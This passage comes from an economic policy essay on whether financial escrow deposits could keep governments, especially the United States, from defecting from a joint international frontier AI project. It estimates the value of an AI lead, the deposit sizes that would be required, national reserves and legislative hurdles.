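Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that automates half of all paid work, equivalent to about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists find hard to measure.

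They then simulate the future, allowing automation to speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

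In other models, explosive growth comes sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Trammell and Korinek review this literature and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but automating research alone might not.

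Most economists expect something between these extremes. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Each group's median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in typical official and private forecasts. Economists expected 3.5 per cent if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under this scenario was 1 to 7 per cent.

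AI has improved quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, but better models alone may not bring the estimates much closer together. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

### What a lead would be worth

By leaving, a state could get AI's economic benefits sooner. These estimates don't measure that gain, because a loyal member's economy would grow too. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, a country that gets every improvement a year early will be about 1 per cent richer than it otherwise would be, for as long as it stays a year ahead. Furman's figures imply that American GDP is about $34 trillion, so a one-year lead would be worth about $340 billion a year to the United States.

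| Assumption about AI | Growth that AI adds each year | Yearly value to the United States of being one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It only saves money on existing tasks | 0.125 points | $43 billion |
| Adoption is widespread, adding 7% over ten years | 0.7 points | $240 billion |
| Progress is rapid, and economists' forecasts are right | 1 point | $340 billion |
| The whole economy improves like the computer industry (growth in 2030) | 4 points | $1,360 billion |
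| Growth reaches 30% a year | 28 points | $9,520 billion |

The third row counts only the difference between the economists' forecast for rapid progress and their main forecast, which already includes some benefit from AI. The last two rows compare growth with a trend of 2 per cent.

The largest value is more than 200 times the smallest, though the lead is the same in every row. A state would also have to gain that lead, which might be difficult even with a large national effort. The survey asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the American government would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. Respondents expected it to add only 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030. That increase would be worth about $68 billion of extra output in the first year, less than the programme's annual cost, although faster growth would add more in later years.

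### The cost of continuing alone

Spending by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives some idea of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the three months to September 2026. At that rate, $70 billion a year, the three-year budget that CFG proposed for a European AI institution would cover Anthropic's expenses for about six months. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

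A state that left suddenly might pay more than this. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter, mainly because it had to buy computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. A departing state would also need to replace its partners' data centres quickly, and it would be competing with private companies for chips. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI building boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of American GDP each year.

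In return, the state could keep all the income from its model. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, slightly less than its expenses. Suppose the joint project had the same revenue and expenses and divided both in proportion to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent under Forethought's plan. If it left and ran the whole business itself, it would take over the other 48 per cent, or about $33 billion of income and $34 billion of costs a year, so on these figures it would gain nothing.

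The income could grow much faster than the costs, since Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. If the departing state had a monopoly, it could also charge far more than Anthropic does, but its former partners could sell access to the same model. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though no rival was selling an identical product.

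### Could a lead be militarily decisive?

A state might accept these costs if AI would let it dominate its rivals. Strategists call an advantage of that size a "decisive strategic advantage", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the arguments that AI could provide one. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI could do AI research and rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months could become the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly superior ones. The leading state might use the superior systems to invent new weapons of mass destruction, or to disable a rival's nuclear forces by cyberattack before the rival could retaliate. It might then keep its advantage indefinitely.

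A government might want a lead in AI for military reasons while the economic value of leaving is still small. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that economic growth has to wait until machines can do nearly every essential task, but an attacker needs to damage only one of them. AI that was superhuman only at writing software could still help someone hack a country's financial system.

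The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state could get far enough ahead to defeat its rivals. A state with very advanced AI might defeat a country that had only today's systems, but a rival slightly behind might have AI good enough to defend itself. A small lead would grow into a large one only if each improvement in AI made the next one come quickly, but improvements may instead become harder to find. Their argument is particularly strong for a member that copies the project's model, because all its partners have that model too. It is weaker if the United States seizes half the computing power, because its partners would then fall behind.

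AI progress would also have to be slow enough for a rival to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that constant innovation could probably preserve a country's ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. But governments usually take a very long time to change their strategic forces. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, a new threat might appear before they had dealt with the last one.

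Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, go no further than saying that it may not be technically possible for AI to shift the balance of power dramatically towards the United States. That uncertainty seems justified, because nobody has seen one state use much more advanced AI against another nuclear power, and the arguments on both sides depend on how fast AI would improve after one state took the lead.

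Even a government that was sure it could win such an advantage would struggle to put a price on it, because nobody has ever bought one and its value would depend on what the government wanted and what it feared its rivals would do. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to leave. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare the value of winning an AI race with that of continued cooperation. For a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, winning is worth little more than cooperating. For one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, winning might be worth two to ten times as much.

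### How the other members might respond

Aarne and Petrie also show how the other members' response could change the decision. Their model has two powers with an agreement to limit AI development. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other abandons it as soon as it finds out, and they race. The agreement is stable if

v(1 − x)p < 1

where v is the value of winning compared with cooperating, x is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and p is the chance that the first to defect wins. Cooperation is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0.

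If winning is worth 1.5 and there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, defecting is worthwhile only if the state has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. That threshold falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth 2, and to 11 per cent if it is worth 10. Aarne and Petrie think that a defector's chance would be close to 50 per cent if its rival found out quickly. Early detection would therefore deter a state that places a fairly low value on winning, but not one that places a very high value on it.

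The model probably makes defection look less attractive than it would be, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would usually prefer defeat to destruction. A joint project would also have more than two members, and some could hurt a defector much more than others could. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the world's computer memory. The United States would find it hard to stay ahead if both stopped supplying it and its chipmakers. New Zealand has no comparable way to punish a defector, and would have little chance of winning a race itself.

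The response might also be violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that countries afraid of falling behind could sabotage the leader's AI or even attack it with missiles. Patell and Guest point out that this danger depends on what rivals believe, so a state might face a preventive attack even if no state could gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a weaker state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. A government that took these risks seriously would subtract a large amount from T.

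Fear can also make leaving more attractive, by reducing R. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first state to build AGI completely dominates the other, which gets almost nothing. Unlike the nuclear powers in the Cold War, a state that waits can't count on being able to retaliate. Waiting also doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, since the rival may go ahead anyway.

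Suppose a member expects to gain $100 billion by staying if everyone else stays. If it comes to believe there is a 40 per cent chance that another member will leave first and make its membership worthless, staying is worth only $60 billion. Leaving has become $40 billion more attractive relative to staying, although nothing about the AI has changed. Each member's deposit could therefore reduce the others' temptation to leave by making them less afraid that someone else will leave first.

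### Three scenarios for the United States

The following scenarios estimate the gain from leaving for the United States, the member with the most to gain under Forethought's plan. They are illustrations based on invented assumptions, not forecasts. The "lead" is how much sooner the American economy would get each improvement in AI than if the country had stayed, perhaps because it no longer had to wait for other members to approve a release. The scenarios assume that GDP stays at $34 trillion and that the extra costs of running the project alone cancel out the extra income, as they nearly do on Anthropic's figures.

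| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that AI adds each year | 0.125 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Size of the lead | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| How long the lead lasts | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Yearly benefit of the lead | $21 billion | $340 billion | $2,720 billion |
| Yearly cost of the other members' response | None | $100 billion | $340 billion |
| Net yearly benefit | $21 billion | $240 billion | $2,380 billion |
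| Discount rate | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Gain from leaving (T − R), in today's money | $40 billion | $1,070 billion | $17,500 billion |

In the low scenario, AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary technology. The other members don't think the departure is worth a trade war, and they catch up within two years. The United States would gain so little that it would have no reason to leave if it had to spend an extra $21 billion a year to replace its partners' computing power.

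In the middle scenario, AI progresses as rapidly as in the survey's fastest scenario and affects growth as the economists predicted. The United States gets ahead by seizing the data centres on its soil, and the others retaliate by restricting trade. The United States would gain $1,070 billion if the others took five years to catch up, but only about $450 billion if they took two. If it had only an even chance of getting the lead but would suffer the trade restrictions for five years either way, its expected gain would be about $310 billion.

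The high scenario uses the growth that Jones and Tonetti simulate for 2030 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. The gain is about half a year's GDP, and it would be larger if the calculation allowed for the economy's growth over the ten years. The discount rate is higher because interest rates usually rise when people expect to be much richer.

A deposit would have to exceed these amounts even if a defector were certain to lose it. The amounts also leave out any military advantage. Suppose American leaders valued a decisive advantage at $100 trillion and thought leaving gave them a 5 per cent chance of getting it. That would add $5 trillion to the gain, raising it in the middle scenario from about $1 trillion to about $6 trillion. A later administration with no wish to dominate other countries might add nothing for military advantage.

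## Could governments afford a sufficient deposit, and would they agree to it?

### The deposits required

Across the three scenarios, the United States would gain between $40 billion and $17.5 trillion by leaving. If a defector has an 80 per cent chance of losing its deposit and a loyal member has a 5 per cent chance, as before, the smallest sufficient deposit is the gain divided by 0.75.

| Scenario | Gain from leaving | Deposit required | Share of American GDP | Deposit required if the chances were 95 and 2 per cent |
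|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $40 billion | $53 billion | 0.2% | $43 billion |
| Middle | $1,070 billion | $1,427 billion | 4.4% | $1,151 billion |
| High | $17,500 billion | $23,333 billion | 71% | $18,817 billion |

Better inspectors and judges would reduce these amounts by about a fifth. Even perfect ones couldn't bring the deposit below the gain itself, so the uncertainty about AI matters far more than the quality of the tribunal.

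### What governments own

A government can most easily pledge its foreign currency and gold. The next table compares four countries. The United States, Japan and New Zealand would be founders of Forethought's project, but China would not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict AI training, and a deposit could also secure a promise of that kind.

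| Billions of dollars, except debt | United States | China | Japan | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 32,640 | 21,550 | 4,340 | about 260 |
| Foreign currency reserves | 39 | 3,405 | about 1,150 | about 20 |
| Gold at $3,720 an ounce | 973 | 291 | about 100 | none |
| Currency and gold together | 1,011 | 3,696 | about 1,250 | about 20 |
| Public debt, share of GDP | 126% | 107% | 204% | a little over 50% |
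| Deposit of 0.2% of GDP (low scenario) | 53 | 35 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Deposit of 4.4% of GDP (middle scenario) | 1,427 | 942 | 190 | 11 |
| Deposit of 71% of GDP (high scenario) | 23,333 | 15,405 | 3,102 | 186 |

The first three GDP figures are forecasts for 2026 from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as reported in Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) and 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). Mappr's *Mapped* gives the IMF's debt projections for the three largest economies. The figure for China's reserves is from the end of October and comes from 每日经济新闻's *中国央行连续第24个月增持黄金* (2026). Japan's reserves and all the New Zealand figures are rounded and date from 2025.

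The United States' gold is worth far more than its official book value. The Federal Reserve's *International Summary Statistics* (2026) values the whole stock at $11 billion, or $42.22 an ounce, which implies about 261.5 million ounces. Gold traded at $3,720 an ounce on 4 December 2026, according to Hoffman's *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7* (2026). At that price the stock would fetch about $973 billion, if selling it didn't depress the price.

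The table leaves out $173 billion of American special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues to its members. The U.S. Treasury's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Balance Sheet* (2026) shows that the United States also owes $158 billion for them, so pledging them would add little.

All four countries could cover the low scenario from what they already own. In the middle scenario, China would have to pledge about a quarter of its currency and gold, Japan less than a sixth and New Zealand roughly half. The United States would be about $416 billion short. Other countries hold dollars as reserves, so the United States has never needed to accumulate much foreign money. The United States, which has the most to gain by leaving, therefore has the fewest suitable assets relative to the size of its economy.

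In the high scenario, no country comes close to affording the deposit. The United States alone would have to deposit almost four times the value of all the gold held by the world's governments and central banks, which peaked at just over $6 trillion in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Why Gold Didn't Actually Overtake Treasury Securities* (2026).

### What a deposit costs each year

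A deposit of $1,427 billion is more than half of what the United States borrows in a year, but the government would still own the money. If it borrowed to pay the deposit, its yearly cost would be the interest on the loan minus the return on the deposit.

Suppose the United States borrows the whole sum for ten years at 5.07 per cent, the yield on 3 December 2026 reported in Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Suppose too that the custodian earns 3.9 per cent on safe, short-term assets. That is close to the Federal Reserve's short-term rate, which it raised to between 3.75 and 4 per cent in September, according to Xinhua's *China's forex reserves fall 1.11 pct in September* (2026).

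| | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Interest the government pays | $72 billion |
| Return on the deposit | $56 billion |
| Net cost | $17 billion |

The deposit's net cost to the United States is about 0.05 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $167 billion over ten years. The 5 per cent risk of wrongful forfeiture adds an expected loss of $71 billion, bringing the total to about $240 billion. Membership would have to be worth at least $24 billion a year to the United States to justify the deposit. That is less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, and a successful frontier AI project could easily provide it.

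Governments already hold large sums on these terms in the form of special drawing rights. In the ten months to July 2026, the Treasury paid $3.6 billion in interest on what it owed for them and earned $4.0 billion on those it held.

The United States could also pledge its gold, which earns nothing now, so it would lose no income by moving the gold to a custodian. It would then have to borrow only the remaining $454 billion, at a net cost of about $5 billion a year. Pledging the gold would cost more if the government would otherwise have sold it to repay debt, but the United States shows little sign of wanting to sell.

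A deposit would be easier still for countries with large reserves. China or Japan could move foreign bonds it already owns into the custodian's account and keep collecting the interest. Japan borrowed yen to buy most of its reserves, so a deposit wouldn't add to its debt, which is the highest of the four. These countries would mainly lose the ability to use the pledged reserves to support their currencies in a crisis. That loss matters more for New Zealand, which would have to pledge half its reserves, than for Japan.

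The gap between the two interest rates would probably widen as the deposit grew, because investors already lend the United States so much. The IMF forecasts that American federal, state and local governments will borrow 8.5 per cent of GDP in 2026, or about $2.8 trillion (reported in 李, 2026, *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫*). It expects American public debt to reach 142 per cent of GDP by 2031 and sees no plan to reduce it. If borrowing for the deposit raised the interest rate on the $33 trillion of federal debt that investors hold by 0.05 percentage points, the government would eventually pay another $16 billion a year, doubling the cost of the deposit.

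The increase may well be small in the middle scenario, because the deposit would add only about 4 per cent to the debt that investors hold, and the government would have an asset to match it. The IMF also considers fiscal risk moderate in the most indebted large economies, including the United States and Japan, because they usually have big bond markets and many ways to adjust their policies. But borrowing $23 trillion would add 71 per cent to the debt that investors hold, and the custodian would have to find that amount of safe assets that the United States didn't control.

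Members could pay in instalments. The United States could build up $1,427 billion over ten years by paying $143 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. The project could also pay each member's share of its profits into the deposit, so governments would not need to find new cash. But a company like Anthropic has so far earned about as much as it spends, so there might be no profits to deposit until the models had become very valuable, and by then members would be tempted to leave.

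### Which assets make good collateral

A state could avoid this trouble by depositing its own bonds. But like a coal company's self-bond, these would be only a promise to pay, which the government could refuse to honour after leaving the project.

If the United States refused to pay and investors then demanded an extra half a percentage point on its $33 trillion of debt, it would eventually pay $165 billion more a year. But a government might persuade investors that it would never treat ordinary lenders the same way, since it had refused to pay only a hostile tribunal. The custodian could prevent a government from defaulting on the tribunal alone by immediately selling the bonds to ordinary investors and buying something else, as the trustee did with the Greek bonds that secured Finland's loans. The state would then have borrowed to fund its deposit, as in the example above.

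A state's own currency is no better, because its central bank can create more. In October 2025, the US Treasury agreed to exchange up to $20 billion for Argentine pesos. Argentina took $2.5 billion and repaid it in December. If it hadn't, the United States would have been left with pesos, whose value depended on the government that had just failed to pay. The dollar is much more stable, but the United States would have the same power over a deposit in dollars as Argentina has over one in pesos.

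Gold doesn't depend on any government's promise, but its price varies a lot. FRED's *U.S. Assets* (2026) puts American reserves at $1,385 billion at the end of 2025, which implies that the gold in them was worth about $1,140 billion. That gold has since lost about $170 billion in value. Christensen's *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (2026) reports that gold had its worst month since 2016 in November. Investors sold it to cover losses on shares, which had fallen because of doubts about technology companies and the AI building boom. At $3,000 an ounce, the American gold would be worth $785 billion.

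If disappointment with AI lowered the deposit's value, the project would suffer little harm, since the gain from leaving would probably fall too. A breakthrough is more worrying, because it could make people expect rapid growth, pushing interest rates up and gold down just as the models became worth taking. One of the analysts Christensen quotes blames gold's weakness partly on a strong economy and the prospect of higher interest rates. To protect against such a fall, the members could require a margin, for instance gold worth 25 per cent more than the required deposit, or a mixture of gold and several foreign currencies. They would have to collect any top-up before the breakthrough.

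### Equal deposits and unequal members

If every member had to deposit $50 billion, the United States would pledge 0.15 per cent of its GDP and New Zealand 19 per cent, which is more than twice New Zealand's reserves. The deposit would hardly restrain the US government, but losing it through a mistake could ruin New Zealand's.

Poorer members would also pay more for each dollar they deposited. A government that borrows at 8 per cent and earns 3.9 per cent on its deposit would lose 4.1 per cent of the deposit each year, more than three times the American rate of loss.

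Setting deposits as a percentage of GDP would be fairer, but it would deter every member equally only if the gain from leaving also grew in proportion to GDP. That is roughly true if the gain is a lead that speeds up economic growth, but not if it comes from selling a stolen model. If an outside power offered New Zealand $50 billion for a copy of the weights, the offer would be worth as much to New Zealand as to any other member. New Zealand would have to deposit $67 billion, a quarter of its GDP, to make refusing the better choice.

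New Zealand couldn't raise that much, so the project would have to reduce the temptation instead. It could let small members use the models remotely without holding the weights. Each member's deposit would then depend on what it could take. A country that hosted no data centres and held no part of the encryption key might need only a token deposit, while the United States, with half the data centres, would need by far the largest.

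### Legislatures and budget rules

American law gives the executive some room to act alone. The Senate must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, but *Treaties Don't Exist* notes that 94 per cent of the international agreements the United States completed between 1946 and 1999 didn't go through this procedure. The procedure can be very slow, as with a tax treaty with Chile that the government signed in 2010 and ratified in 2023.

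Money is harder to arrange. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated by law, so both houses would have to vote for a large deposit even if the president had joined the project by executive agreement. The main exception is the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury used for Argentina without a new vote. In July 2026 the fund was worth $44 billion net of its debts, less than the low scenario requires. More than half of the money was in American government securities, leaving about $19 billion of euros and yen that would make good collateral. The fund exists to stabilise exchange rates, so a president who used it for an AI project could expect a lawsuit.

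Congress would argue about how to count the deposit. If the budget recorded it as ordinary spending, the deposit in the middle scenario would add the equivalent of half a year's borrowing to the deficit, and opponents could point to the hospitals and aircraft carriers the money might have bought. If the budget recorded only the expected loss, the figure would be much smaller. Congress used the second method for a similar commitment in 2009, when it approved up to $108 billion for the IMF, mostly as a credit line, and budget officials put the cost at about $5 billion. But when governments agreed in 2010 to enlarge members' permanent contributions to the IMF, Congress took until December 2015 to approve the American share, even though most of the money came from reducing the earlier credit line.

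Money the US government borrowed for a deposit would count against the federal debt limit, even though the deposit is an asset. The government owed $40.82 trillion on 27 November 2026, $272 billion more than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *US federal debt reaches $40.82 trillion on Nov. 27, Treasury says* (2026). Congress set the limit at $41.1 trillion in July 2025, which leaves room for only a few hundred billion dollars. A gold deposit would avoid this problem because it requires no borrowing.

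European governments face a version of the same rule. When an EU country borrows to buy a financial asset, its deficit doesn't rise but its gross debt does, and the EU assesses both. Germany and the Netherlands would therefore look more indebted after borrowing to pay a deposit, even though they could expect to get it back.

Germany's experience also suggests how a government might persuade its parliament to approve a deposit. When the euro countries set up their permanent rescue fund in 2012, Germany paid in about 22 billion euros and promised up to 168 billion more. Opponents sued, and the Constitutional Court allowed Germany to join on condition that its total liability couldn't rise above 190 billion euros without Germany's consent. Legislators might similarly accept a large deposit more readily if they knew it was the most their country could lose. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile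 with a deposit that had to grow each time the project trained a better model, since every increase would need another vote.

China's leaders face no comparable vote. They could approve a deposit quickly, but they could decide to abandon it just as quickly.

### Assets within a rival's reach

Governments already keep trillions of dollars where another state could freeze them. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve held $2.6 trillion of American government securities for foreign governments and central banks, down from $2.9 trillion at the end of 2022, the year Western governments froze Russia's reserves. GoldSeek reports that the sanctions made some countries wary of dollar assets, and the head of the European Central Bank has said that geopolitical tensions are driving central banks to buy gold. China has bought gold for 24 months in a row.

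A decline of a tenth in three and a half years suggests that most governments still find the risk acceptable. But governments hold these securities for convenience and can sell them whenever they become nervous. A deposit would be useful only if its owner couldn't withdraw it at such a moment, so governments that are willing to hold the securities might well refuse to make a deposit.

The United States may be the most reluctant to agree. It is used to holding other countries' assets and has had little reason to trust foreigners with its own. A president who proposed moving a trillion dollars of gold abroad would have to explain to voters why an ally's judges might decide to keep it. Transferring ownership of the gold but leaving it in Fort Knox would provide little security, because the American government could take it back. Italy pledged gold without moving it, but that gold was already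 in a third country, in New York.

### When the leader who defects doesn't bear the loss

The calculations so far treat a state as one person who both gains from leaving and loses the deposit. In practice, a president decides whether to leave the project and taxpayers lose the money, many of them after the president has left office.

Suppose the United States has borrowed $1,427 billion for its deposit, and a later president with two years left in office is thinking about leaving the project. Forfeiting the deposit wouldn't require a new tax. The government would go on paying $72 billion a year in interest but would lose the $56 billion a year that the deposit earned, so the president would have to find $111 billion over two years. In the middle scenario, leaving brings the country a net benefit of $240 billion a year, or $480 billion over the same two years. A president who considered only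 the rest of the term would leave, even though the deposit was large enough to deter the country as a whole.

This probably exaggerates the danger. A new lead in AI might take years to raise incomes, while other countries' trade restrictions could hurt immediately. The president's opponents would also keep reminding voters of the lost $1.4 trillion. But a leader who faced defeat at the next election, or who expected AI to keep him in power, might still take that risk.

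One remedy is to pay the return on the deposit directly to citizens, who would then lose income as soon as their government broke the treaty. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and cutting that dividend is very unpopular. If the United States paid out the return on its deposit in the same way, each American would receive about $160 a year. But the return would no longer help to pay the interest on the loan, so the government would have to find the full $72 billion a year instead of $17 billion.

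The same difference in timing makes a deposit hard to introduce. The government that posts it has to win the vote, face accusations of handing gold to foreigners and start paying the interest. Much of the benefit comes later, when the deposit restrains its successors. A government that expects its opponents to win the next election has more reason to accept this, because it may want to bind them to the project.

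### Why states have seldom used escrow

Lehmann ends his criticism of smart treaties by wondering why nations haven't used escrow agreements more. He describes two. In 1981, Iran deposited the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 prices as part of the Algiers Accords, which ended the crisis over the American diplomats it had held. In 2003, Libya deposited the equivalent of $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank to end sanctions imposed over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103.

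Lehmann mentions that freezing money is costly but doesn't answer his question. The interest rates above suggest that this cost is only a small part of the answer. At a gap of 1.17 percentage points, a deposit the size of Libya's would cost about $54 million a year, which any large government could pay.

The two cases point to other explanations. Iran and Libya were both under heavy pressure. Iran's money came from assets the United States had already frozen, and Libya wanted to escape sanctions. Powerful states can demand deposits from weak ones and refuse to post any themselves, so deposits become associated with defeat and distrust, much as hostages were in Rome. A government asked for a deposit may feel that the others are treating it as a suspect.

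Both deposits also secured payments. Iran's covered a tribunal's awards to American claimants, and Libya's was compensation for the victims' families. In both cases, as with Italy's gold, anyone could tell whether the money had been paid. Most treaties instead concern conduct, such as how a government treats its neighbours or what its laboratories are doing, and someone has to judge whether the government has complied. States are reluctant to let outsiders make that judgement even when no money depends on it.

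Governments may also have found little use for escrow because few promises fall between those too easy to need it and those too hard for it to secure. When two countries trade every day, each can punish the other by trading less, so a deposit would add little. When war or survival is at stake, the deposit required may be larger than any government will pledge. Lehmann expects the right amount to be difficult to negotiate because it has to balance every state's costs and benefits.

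Escrow may also be rare because governments often want to be able to break the treaties they sign, and a deposit would make that harder. No single explanation fits every case, but governments' reluctance to be judged and their wish to keep a way out seem the most important, and a joint AI project would remove neither.

### The best case for agreement

Still, a country could lose more by staying out of a joint AI project than by staying out of most treaties. If the members controlled the best models and the supply of advanced chips, a country that refused to post a deposit would fall behind in both. Scher and colleagues' proposal also assumes that governments are seriously afraid of uncontrolled AI. If they are, they would have another reason to want the project to succeed, and might see the deposit as a small price for making sure nobody else broke the agreement.

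That last benefit alone could cover the cost of the deposit. Suppose membership is worth $100 billion a year to the United States, or $1,000 billion over ten years, as long as the others stay. Suppose also that, without deposits, there is a 40 per cent chance that another member will leave early and make membership worthless. The United States then expects to gain $600 billion. If deposits by all the members cut this chance to 10 per cent, it expects to gain $900 billion, which is $300 billion more. Its own deposit of $1,427 billion costs it about $240 billion over the ten years, leaving a net gain of about $60 billion before counting anything its partners might do in return for its own commitment.

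In Williamson's model, the buyer that posts the hostage gets a lower price. The United States might similarly gain a great deal from its partners by posting a deposit. If it had something substantial to lose by seizing the data centres, the Netherlands and South Korea might be willing to close their national programmes and guarantee supplies of chipmaking machines and memory. Without that security, they would be sensible to keep an alternative at home.

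How governments present the deposit would also matter. A finance minister could truthfully describe it as savings that the country would lose only by breaking the agreement. The money would remain in the country's name, an independent manager would invest it, and the return would go to the national budget every year. Voters in several countries are used to public investment funds of this kind.

The main weakness in this case is that the United States has more bargaining power than its partners. It would have a majority of the votes in Forethought's plan and has most of the leading companies. Its partners might join without an American deposit because they had no better choice, and American negotiators, knowing this, could insist on deposits from everyone else. The American deposit matters most, but the United States is also the member best able to refuse. It would probably agree only if it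 needed something, such as Dutch machines, that its partners were prepared to withhold.

### Where the limits bind

The financial limit can be only partly calculated. The United States could pledge about $1.0 trillion of gold and foreign currency without borrowing. At the same chances of detection and error, this would deter a gain from leaving of about $760 billion, which is less than the middle scenario. To pledge more it would have to borrow, and how much it could borrow is a matter of judgement. Doubling its borrowing for a year would raise another $2.8 trillion. Investors might tolerate that once, for an asset the government still owned, but probably not several times. A reasonable guess is that the limit is around $4 trillion, enough to deter a gain of $3 trillion, which is between the middle and high scenarios.

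Any estimate of how large a deposit governments would agree to rests almost entirely on judgement, because no government has faced this choice. Italy's precedent is encouraging. In the 1970s it pledged 522 tonnes of gold, which would be worth about $62 billion today, slightly more than the low scenario requires. But Italy needed a loan urgently, and its gold secured a debt that both sides could measure. Congress approved $108 billion for the IMF in the middle of a financial crisis. These precedents suggest that the United States might agree to a deposit of about $100 billion if its leaders badly wanted the project, and that a much larger deposit would require widespread fear of what would happen without the project. A $100 billion deposit would deter a government from breaking the agreement for a gain of up to $75 billion, which is nearly twice the gain in the low scenario and about a fourteenth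 of the gain in the middle one.

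## Would a deposit still deter a state that had powerful AI?

A deposit of $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of American GDP. If AI made the United States ten times richer, the same deposit would be 0.03 per cent, and losing it would hurt about as much as losing $10 billion does now. If AI also made the country much stronger than everyone else, it might take the money back. A state may therefore be much richer and stronger when it decides whether to leave a joint project than it was when it posted the deposit.

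### A promise not to attack

Patell and Guest study this problem for a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. A rival that didn't believe the promise might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI.

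Public promises would do little, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. Spending money to show good faith would do even less, because an aggressive government would gladly pay too, since it has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. Patell and Guest find escrow more promising because the government would lose the money only if it broke its word.

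In their model, the United States posts a deposit m. The rival then attacks at once, at a cost of c to each side, or waits. If it waits, the United States acquires powerful AI and can dominate the rival, which an aggressive government values at V_D. That government holds back only if

V_D ≤ m

This is the earlier rule for deposit size when forfeiture is certain. A restrained government is willing to post the deposit because it would never forfeit it. An aggressive government is willing to post it too, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces. The rival is safe anyway, because even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by attacking. The deposit could reveal a government's intentions only if an aggressive government would rather fight an early war than have an advantage it couldn't use.

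A promise to stay in a joint project differs from the promise Patell and Guest consider. Their restrained government gains nothing by breaking its promise, but a government with no wish to harm anyone might still gain by leaving a joint project, for instance because its partners keep voting to delay a useful model. The partners also have less to fear, since they can keep their own AI programmes instead of going to war if they doubt the promise.

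A joint project would also shift the balance of power differently from Patell and Guest's hardest case, in which only the United States has powerful AI. Every member would have it, so the members would be more evenly matched, but all of them would become stronger than a custodian outside the project. A neutral country that could safely hold the deposits at the start might need the members' protection by the end.

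### When money matters less

A penalty that is large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, which is one form of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose a state that leaves with powerful AI values its deposit at only a fraction f of what it was worth before. It then expects to lose fqK by defecting, where q is the chance of forfeiture. A loyal member still expects to lose eK through errors. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

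K ≥ (T − R) / (fq − e)

The next table uses the earlier figures, in which a defector loses its deposit 80 per cent of the time, a loyal member loses it 5 per cent of the time, and the gain from leaving is 60 billion dollars.

| Value of the deposit after leaving (f) | Smallest deposit that deters | Smallest deposit if loyal members also value it at f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion |
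| 0.5 | 171 billion | 160 billion |
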